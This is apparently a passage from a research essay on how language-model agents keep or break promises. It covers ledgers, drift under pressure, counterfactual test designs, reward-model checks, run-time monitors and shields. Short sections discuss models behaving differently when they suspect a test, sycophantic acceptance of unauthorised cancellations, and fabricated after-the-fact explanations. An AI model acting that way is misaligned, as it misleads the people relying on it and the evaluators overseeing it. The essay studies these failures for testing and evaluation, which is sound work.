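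The two errors therefore have different causes. Overrides happen when the agent loses track of whether it still owes anything, while unauthorised releases happen when it doesn't apply the rule about who may cancel, even though the larger models can follow that rule once somebody states it. Letting the small models reason before replying had the same effect as using a larger model. Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9%, but its unauthorised releases became more common.

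Reward is a more plausible cause of unauthorised releases than of overrides. Wei and colleagues compare unauthorised releases to sycophancy, in which models tell people what they want to hear. A reward based on how pleased the latest speaker is would encourage such releases, because the colleague who says "don't bother" is in the conversation and Alice, who made the request, may not be. A reward machine that accepted a release only from someone with standing would penalise the agent for dropping her request. It would also penalise overrides, but an agent that has lost track of a release can't respond to that penalty without a better record.

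### Ledgers that agents keep themselves

In practice nobody supplies a perfect note, so Wei and colleagues let five of the models keep their own notes. Each model used one tool to add a promise to a ledger and another to change the promise's status, and it saw the ledger after every message. The table shows how often each model handled an episode correctly, which included telling Alice about certain cancellations by others. "Policy" means the paragraph on who may cancel.

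| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |

For GPT-6 Luna, the policy alone added 20 points and the ledger alone added 14. Together they added 54, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The ledger nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models. But without the policy, the models recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid releases in 42% to 85% of runs, and acted on those entries. Gemma's rate of unauthorised releases, after subtracting the baseline for forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. With the policy, GPT-6 Luna never recorded a false release.

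The researchers wrote the first entry in each ledger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model notices that it has made a promise, which may be the harder part. *StateWise* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to write out all the rules currently in force before each answer. Its lists were correct 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others and never noted that the user had withdrawn any. It also followed the current rules less often than when it answered without listing them first. Unlike with the ledger, the model had to reconstruct the whole list each time instead of changing one entry when something happened.

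*StateWise* concludes that a program should compile the record and that models need training to follow it. A reward machine divides the work similarly, keeping the record outside the agent and showing the agent the current state. The ledger results suggest that a good record can improve behaviour even when the reward stays the same.

### Drifting away from earlier commitments

Sometimes an agent's answers gradually stop matching what it agreed to, even though nobody has cancelled the agreement and no single task has fallen due. For example, a scheduling assistant confirms that Bob isn't free on Tuesday, then several turns later schedules him for Tuesday.

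*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tests models on DRIFT-Bench, a set of 816 puzzles about seating plans, schedules and logic grids. Each turn adds one to three constraints, and the model must give a full solution that satisfies all of them so far. The system keeps a record of the constraints, and a solver checks whether the record is consistent and whether the answer respects it. In the best of four methods, the model could retry twice after an error. Of the errors that remained, 98–100% were answers that violated a consistent record.

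Kawada describes this as forgetting, but the numbers fit another explanation at least as well. With retries, gpt-oss-120b solved 93% of puzzles in turn 1 and 40% in turn 10. Suppose it had a 93% chance of satisfying each turn's new constraints, and handled old constraints exactly as well as new ones. By turn 10 it would satisfy everything with a probability of

$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

For Qwen3-8B, which started at 72%, the same calculation gives 4%, and the observed figure was 6%. This is only a rough check, because the constraints aren't independent. Still, most of the decline could occur without any forgetting, because the puzzles get harder.

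Showing the models a list of the constraints also did little. It improved accuracy by about 2 points for one model, lowered it by 2 to 3 points for two others and had no clear effect on the fourth. Kawada suggests that the list takes up room in the prompt that a small model needs for reasoning. Either way, the main obstacle is that satisfying many constraints at once is difficult. A solver could easily provide a reward that accounts for every earlier constraint, but that reward would help only if it made the models better at solving such puzzles.

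*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has agents narrate an interactive story, where the commitments are looser. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns 100 film synopses into story worlds, each with a list of facts and commitments. Some commitments must stay true, some require one event to happen before another, and some are goals to reach. A language model acts as a difficult player who tries to skip ahead or bend the rules. The run ends at the first conflict, for example if the narrator has locked a door and then lets somebody walk through it.

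GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but it avoided conflicts for 20 turns in only 42% of the stories. All six are older than today's leading models. Many of these conflicts don't involve promises in the strict sense. For example, a narrator who says that a door is locked commits to standing by that claim rather than promising to act. Singh calls this a dialectical commitment.

Ma and colleagues suggest three causes: models keep no explicit record of the story, their training to predict text doesn't directly penalise contradictions, and they tend to go along with what the player says. They tested the first and third on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows an approximate rate per turn for each kind of conflict, calculated as the share of runs that ended in that conflict divided by the average number of turns per run.

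| Setup | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward player | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Awkward player, narrator with a memory system | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Cooperative player | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The memory system nearly eliminated broken commitments, which supports the first explanation. It also made the narrator more likely to ignore the player, perhaps because its summaries left out details of what the player had just done. The narrator broke commitments and contradicted facts much less often with a cooperative player, so pressure from the player also matters. The experiments did not vary training, so they did not test the second explanation.

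Pressure can cause a model to drift from a commitment even when it can still read the commitment. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs with firm constraints, then pushed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add another component. In separate copies of the conversation, Kruthof asked the models to restate the constraints. The brief was still in the text they could read, and they restated the constraints almost perfectly, but many of their final proposals did not comply with the brief.

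The share of runs that restated the constraints correctly but failed to respect at least one depended on which model was the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the cases Opus found, the proposal had stretched a constraint rather than clearly violated it. Human raters who checked a sample found outright violations in 7.7% of proposals written in a single reply and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

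*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) likewise separates recalling a constraint from obeying it. In Kruthof's experiment, the models failed because they gave more weight to the user's latest request than to the original brief, not because they forgot the brief or lacked tools. Of the failures described here, this is the closest to a failure of motivation. When the user only wrote "Continue" for the same number of turns, the proposals stayed closer to the brief.

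A different reward would plausibly help. A rater asked only whether the new version is more novel will prefer a proposal that quietly goes over budget, but a rater who has the brief at hand can mark it down. The low rate for GPT-5.4 shows that a model can improve a proposal and mostly stay within the brief, but it doesn't show whether the model's rewards taught it to do so. Asking the models to review the brief during the conversation made less difference and reduced the problem in only some of them.

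## How commitment-keeping can be tested

If an assistant checks the budget figures in turn 20, one conversation can't show whether it did so because it had promised to or would have checked them anyway. A tester needs to compare two conversations that reach the same final budget and the same request for a shorter title, and differ only in whether the assistant promised the check in turn 2.

### Two histories that end in the same situation

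The tester runs the versions with and without the promise many times each and counts how often the assistant checks the figures. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the promise. It is zero for any policy that ignores the promise, whether that policy checks the figures always, never or half of the time.

Suppose the assistant checks the figures in 90% of the conversations with a promise and 85% of those without. A test that counted only kept promises would report 90%, but the promise adds just 5 points. An effect this small also takes many trials to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

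$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

trials, which here is 7.85 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680. With 300 trials per version, the tester would miss the effect more than half of the time. If the promise raised the rate from 60% to 90%, about 29 trials per version would be enough, so it helps to choose acts that the assistant seldom does unprompted.

Running one scenario 680 times measures the effect in that scenario only. If the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 20 scenarios has a standard error of at least 10/√20 ≈ 2.2 points, however often the tester runs each one. An effect of 5 points is then barely detectable. With 100 scenarios, the error from variation between scenarios falls to 1 point. Wei and colleagues used workplace chats to test who may cancel a promise, and their reported results cover six kinds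 of promise. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, with a 95% interval of 0% to 50%.

Studies that only count kept promises don't test what the agent would have done without promising. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked 525 promises to send money or products in a simulated market. The agents kept 31.5% of the promises they made in neutral emails and 56.9% of those in emails labelled as misaligned. How often they would have sent the same things without promising is unknown, so neither figure shows how much the promises affected what they sent.

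Asking the agent about its commitments is an even weaker test. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), models from three families expressed strong commitment to following their instructions in every run, but then violated those instructions under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

The tester also has to decide what the history without a promise should contain. If the user never mentions a check in that history, the comparison mixes the effect of the promise with the effect of the request. If the assistant refuses, the comparison mixes in the effect of the refusal. A cleaner comparison has the user express the same wish in both histories, with the assistant replying "I'll check every figure once the budget is final" in one and "Checking every figure once the budget is final is a sensible step" in the other.

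Scoring should depend on what the agent did. Wei and colleagues used a program that counted a promise as carried out only if the agent called the right tool with the right details after the promise's condition was met. A language model acting as judge might give too much weight to the promise. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict people's moves in a game similar to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When a player announced a move they had not yet made in that game, reading the announcement raised the models' average estimate of the probability of that move from 13% to 69%. Players made the announced move 40% of the time.

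### Controls for other explanations

A difference in behavior between the two histories doesn't yet show that the assistant responds to the promise as a promise. The words "I'll check every figure" may remind it to check, or make the user's wish seem stronger. Further versions of the conversation can distinguish these explanations. Each column of the table describes an agent with only one reason to do the check.

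| What happened before turn 20 | Keeps its own promises | Does what the user seems to want | Does whatever the transcript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned a check | no | no | no |
| The user wanted a check, but nobody promised one | no | yes | yes |
| The assistant promised a check | yes | yes | yes |
| The assistant promised, and the user released it | no | no | yes |
| Another assistant promised, then handed over the work | no | yes | yes |

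A real assistant will probably have several of these reasons at once, so the tester compares rates instead of looking for a perfect match with one column.

Testers should look at whether the assistant finds out that a promise has become impossible to keep and tells the user. Wei and colleagues included versions in which a colleague claimed that the promised action was impossible, for example because the room was closed. Without a policy on cancellations, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the claim in 65% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 56%, and the other four models in at most 35%.

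Some commitments are impossible to keep from the start. Tang and colleagues call these empty commitments, and a test should count them separately. Otherwise, an agent that misjudges its abilities would look like one that breaks its word.

To measure the effect of delay, the tester can place the promise either one turn or eighteen turns before the budget arrives. Each delay needs a matching conversation without the promise, because a longer conversation may itself change how often the assistant checks figures. If the promise raises the checking rate by 50 points after one turn but only 5 after eighteen, the assistant responds to promises but loses track of them over the longer delay.

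The experiment by Wei and colleagues has much of this design, including the releases and the delays, but no version without a promise.

### Raising the gain from breaking the promise

An agent may keep every promise in a test because keeping them is easy. The tester can make breaking the promise steadily more attractive until the agent breaks it, then repeat the procedure for the same action in the history without a promise.

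Suppose doing the check lowers the assistant's score by $k$ points. Without a promise, the assistant does the check as long as $k$ is below 10, because a correct application is worth 10 points to it. With a promise, it does the check as long as $k$ is below 70. The promise is therefore worth 60 points, which is the weight $\lambda$ in the history-dependent utility. If the assistant stopped checking at 70 with or without a promise, it would be very diligent, but its promise would have no effect on whether it checks.

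The measurement can also show whether $\lambda$ is the same across promises. If the figure is 60 for a promise to check a budget and 5 for an equally important promise to proofread a letter, no single weight describes the agent's behaviour.

A tester cannot easily raise $k$ in an ordinary conversation without changing something else. Increasing the number of figures from 10 to 1,000 makes the check more difficult as well as more tedious, so some failures will be mistakes. Making the user impatient may suggest that they no longer want the check. Stated points are easier to adjust, but a prompt that tells a model to collect points is also an instruction to put points first.

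### How experiments on people separated the motives

Economists have studied whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint somebody who relies on it. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students play a trust game. Player A can stay out, and both then get $5. If A comes in, player B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it lands on 1. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1.

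Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let $\tau$ be how likely B thinks A considers a roll. A then expects 10τ dollars on average, and taking the $14 is worth $14 - \gamma \cdot 10\tau$ to B, where $\gamma$ measures B's sensitivity to guilt. B rolls if this is less than 10, that is, if

$$\gamma\,\tau > 0.4.$$

If a promise raises $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold that sensitivity must exceed falls from 0.8 to 0.5. On this theory, a promise works only through the expectations it creates.

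When nobody could send messages, 44% of the B players rolled. When B could write to A first, 67% did. Messages from A to B had no such effect. In the sessions where B could write, including some in which staying out paid $7, B rolled 79% of the time after making a promise and 33% when it hadn't. B players who rolled also thought that A expected it more than those who didn't roll thought so.

These results fit the guilt theory, but they also fit a simpler one. The B players chose whether to promise, and people who intend to roll may be more willing to say so. Their choices may also have shaped their beliefs, since people who are about to roll may assume that others expect it of them.

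People might also have behaved well because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun with a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out concern about what an outsider might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates by switching partners. In each of eight rounds, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs before learning which of them would make B's choice, with payoffs in euros. About 79% promised to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know whether a switch had taken place. The partners' expectations could therefore depend only on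 whether they had received a promise, not on who was now deciding.

The next table covers deciders who had promised to roll. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly they thought their partner expected a roll.

| The decider's partner | Rolled | Perceived expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| Someone who had a promise from another student | 54% | 0.76 |
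| Someone who had no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Deciders thought that partners who had received a promise from another student expected more than partners who had received none, yet they treated the two groups almost identically. They rolled much more often when they had made the promise themselves. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their promises regardless of what their partners expect.

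In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues repeated the design in Rome and also varied expectations by telling each pair that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. A person who has received a promise should expect less when a switch is likely, because the decider will probably be someone who never promised them anything. The table again covers deciders who had promised to roll.

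| Chance of a switch | Rolled for the person they had promised | Rolled for someone else's promisee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (higher expectations) | 51% | 47% |
| 75% (lower expectations) | 58% | 28% |

Higher expectations did not make people keep their own promises more often. But the gap between one's own promise and someone else's, which was 19 points in Jena, was 30 points when a switch was likely and 4 when it was unlikely. The 47% comes from only 47 decisions, so that gap is uncertain. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer, who varied expectations in another way and found that they did affect promise-keeping. The evidence supports a motive to keep one's word for its own sake, but the strength of that motive seems to vary with the setting.

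### Adapting the designs to language models

To test whether a promise affects a model's later behavior, a tester can let the model make a promise in its own words, copy the conversation, and replace the promise with a neutral reply in one copy. Both copies then continue from the same point. This is impossible with people, whose promises are harder to study because trustworthy people may promise more often. Copying the conversation removes that problem, but the results only cover requests the model accepts.

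Tests should preferably use a promise the model wrote itself. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players who could send only a ready-made promise or nothing behaved much as players did when no messages were possible. Models may also respond differently to a scripted promise than to one they have written.

To adapt Vanberg's switch, the tester can give a model the user's earlier conversation with another assistant that had promised the check. In the comparison version, the same words appear as the model's own. The user doesn't know about the handover, so they expect the same thing in both versions. However, a replacement that works for the same company may reasonably take over its predecessor's commitments, as a new employee would, so the comparison is cleaner if the other assistant belongs to an unrelated company and nobody has asked the model to take over its obligations.

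A test can vary the user's expectation while keeping the promise fixed by having the user reply either "Great, I'm counting on that" or "Assistants usually forget, so I won't rely on it". The second reply resembles the case of the sister who lends money without expecting to see it again, on which the philosophical accounts disagree. An agent that tracks only how far it has assured the user should do the promised check less often after the second reply, while an agent that treats the promise itself as binding should do it equally often after both, since the user has not released the agent from the promise.

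The closest experiment with language models concerns opinions rather than promises. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to respond to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model an answer it had not preferred, described as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o shifted its preference to the planted answer 91% of the time when the answer was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. In the five newer models, the gap between the "own answer" and "another AI's answer" conditions was only 5 to 27 percentage points.

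The label "yours" can therefore change what a model does even when the content is the same and the label is false. Another control for the promise test is to have the user say "You promised to check the figures" when the transcript contains no such promise. An assistant without access to earlier conversations may not be able to rule the claim out, but one with the full record should point out the mistake. If it treats the invented promise as binding, users can commit it to things it never agreed to do. Newer models respond less to the label, which may make them harder to manipulate in this way, but Wang and Koch did not test whether these models also give less weight to promises they really made.

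### Checking the reward itself

The tests so far apply to the agent, but a similar edit can show whether the reward model's score for the later act depends on the earlier promise. This check is a proposal, and it requires access to that model, which outsiders usually lack.

Let $c_1$ be the conversation with the promise and $c_0$ the same conversation with a neutral reply in its place. Let $y$ be a reply in turn 20 that contains the title and the check, and $y'$ one that contains only the title. The tester has the reward model score both replies in both conversations and calculates

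$$D = \bigl[r(c_1,y) - r(c_1,y')\bigr] - \bigl[r(c_0,y) - r(c_0,y')\bigr].$$

Comparing $r(c_1,y)$ directly with $r(c_0,y)$ would be misleading, because raters' choices don't fix the general level of the scores in a conversation. Subtracting within each conversation removes that level. For example:

| Conversation | Title and check | Title only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the promise | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
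| Without the promise | 1.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

Here $D$ is 1.0. Under the usual assumption about ratings, this reward model predicts that raters will prefer the reply with the check 69% of the time after a promise and 45% of the time without one. If $D$ is zero across many conversations, the reward is history-blind in practice, even though the reward model receives the whole transcript as input.

Other researchers have used related edits for different purposes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to a reply or removes it, then scores the result with the same reward model. The editing model is instructed to leave unrelated content, errors, length and style unchanged. *RMGAP* (2026) keeps four replies fixed and changes the request, so that each reply is the best one for a different request. Editing a promise in turn 2 would apply the same idea to an earlier part of the conversation.

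Any edit may shift the scores a little, so the tester should also measure $D$ after changing an irrelevant sentence in turn 2. Another edit can leave the promise in place but have the user release the agent from it. A reward that tracks commitments should then favour the check no more than it does without a promise. If it still favours the check more than that, it rewards doing what an earlier message mentioned.

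Running both tests on the same system helps locate a fault. If the reward depends on the promise but the assistant's behaviour doesn't, the assistant may have lost track of the promise, or training may not have taught it to respond to it. If the assistant responds to promises even though $D$ is zero, it must have learned to do so elsewhere, perhaps from the human writing it was first trained on.

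### Monitors and proofs

Tests before release cover only the situations testers anticipated, but a run-time monitor follows the agent while it works. The monitor tracks the agent's commitments using a temporal formula, like those that define rewards for reward machines. In the grant example, it records the promise as waiting in turn 2 and as active when the budget arrives. If the user then says they are about to submit the application, the monitor can remind the assistant before it breaks the promise.

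The form of a promise determines whether a monitor can confirm that it has been kept or broken. A promise to keep a draft private, $\Box\neg\text{leak}$, means that a leak never happens. A single leak breaks the promise, but the monitor cannot confirm that it has been kept while it is still in force. A promise to check the figures at some point, $\Diamond\text{check}$, is kept as soon as the assistant checks them. The monitor can report a breach only if this promise has a deadline, such as the submission of the application, because otherwise the assistant could still check the figures later.

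The monitor also depends on labels, and false alarms are a particular problem when breaches are rare. Suppose an agent breaks 1% of its promises, and the monitor detects 90% of the breaches but mistakes 2% of the kept promises for broken ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 31\%.$$

An unnecessary reminder does little harm, so this may be acceptable for prompting the assistant, but it would be a poor basis for penalising the assistant.

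A stricter device, called a shield, blocks any action that would violate an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used one while training agents to move around a grid without collecting coins, although the coins carried a reward. Their result shows that an agent's record behind a shield can be a poor guide to how it would behave without one. With some initial guesses about the rewards, agents that pursued only the reward never violated the obligation while the shield was active. Without it, their policies would have respected the obligation less than 20% of the time on average. The agents didn't need to learn to avoid the coins, because the shield blocked them from collecting any.

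For small policies, a proof can replace testing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a complete model of the environment, with every state, action and transition probability. Their program calculates the best policy and deletes every action that this policy doesn't take. A standard tool then calculates whether what remains satisfies a formula such as

$$P_{\ge 0.75}\,[\neg\Diamond\,\text{playground}],$$

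which means that the agent has at least a 75% chance of never entering the playground. For a promise, "playground" would become "breach".

The method was tried on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. On an ordinary computer, checking whether the best policy satisfied an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds for each of the seven formulas reported. The check covers everything that can happen in the model, including events too rare to turn up in a test.

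The program assumes there is only one optimal policy, and if there are several, it picks one. In the drill example, with a bonus of exactly 2 for returning any drill, returning only borrowed drills and returning none are both optimal. The program might therefore certify the honest policy while the trained agent follows another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the method could be changed to require every optimal policy to meet the obligation.

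A proof also needs states that record the promise, because otherwise the formula can't refer to it. Recording ten promises, each of which can be free, waiting or owed, would turn the cart's 50,000 states into nearly 3 billion. The method can't be applied directly to a language model in conversation, because nobody has a complete list of the possible conversations or their probabilities. It could cover a small program that keeps the ledger of promises and decides when to issue a reminder, but not the model that reads the reminder.

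### Limits of testing by behaviour

An agent that breaks no promises in a test may still have a substantial failure rate. An agent that breaks 1% of its promises has a $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ chance of getting through 300 trials without a breach. Zero breaches in 300 trials therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but an assistant that makes a million promises a day could still break 10,000 a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials.

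These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. In the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcement in 1,000 Weakest Link decisions, but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The 1,000 decisions came from only 20 groups of players, so they provide less information than 1,000 separate trials would.

Models sometimes write that they might be in a test, and they may behave differently when they do. Comparing a history that contains a promise with one that doesn't offers some protection, because a general tendency to behave well under observation raises both rates. But a prominent promise followed by a chance to forget it may reveal the purpose of the test. A model that detects this would keep the promise because it is being tested, which would raise the rate only in the history with the promise. Testers can reduce this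 risk by changing one sentence in a real conversation, since the result looks less like an invented scenario.

A model's explanation isn't enough to establish why it acted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments that made models answer at different points in their reasoning, to find out when their preferred action stopped changing. It typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text also stated a choice, the preference had almost always stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Reasons that a model writes after its preference stops changing can't have produced that preference, though they may describe it accurately.

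*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how an explanation can be made up afterwards. A model was told to secretly choose one of ten options. When it was asked later, its answers were spread across all ten, so it had no hidden choice to report. Once it had named an option, it gave reasons that fitted that option. An assistant that says "I checked the figures because I had promised to" may likewise be fitting a reason to what it did. Removing the promise and seeing whether the assistant still checks the figures gives better evidence than its explanation.

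Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent respects promises or fears a penalty. An agent that gives up as much as 60 points to keep its word acts the same as one that expects to lose 60 points for breaking it. The tester can try to distinguish them by changing the chance of detection. If the penalty is 60 points, an agent that fears it should give up at most 30 points when it expects others to notice half of all breaches, and at most 6 when it expects them to notice one in ten. An agent that respects promises should still give up to 60 points in both cases.

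This test works only if the agent believes what the tester says about detection. A model that has learned to suspect tests may assume that someone is always watching. Another model may expect no penalty but keep its promises out of a habit formed by past penalties. Experiments on people have a similar limit. Vanberg accepts that those who kept their word may have done so to avoid feeling guilty. The switch of partners showed that this guilt would have come from breaking their own promise, not just from disappointing someone.
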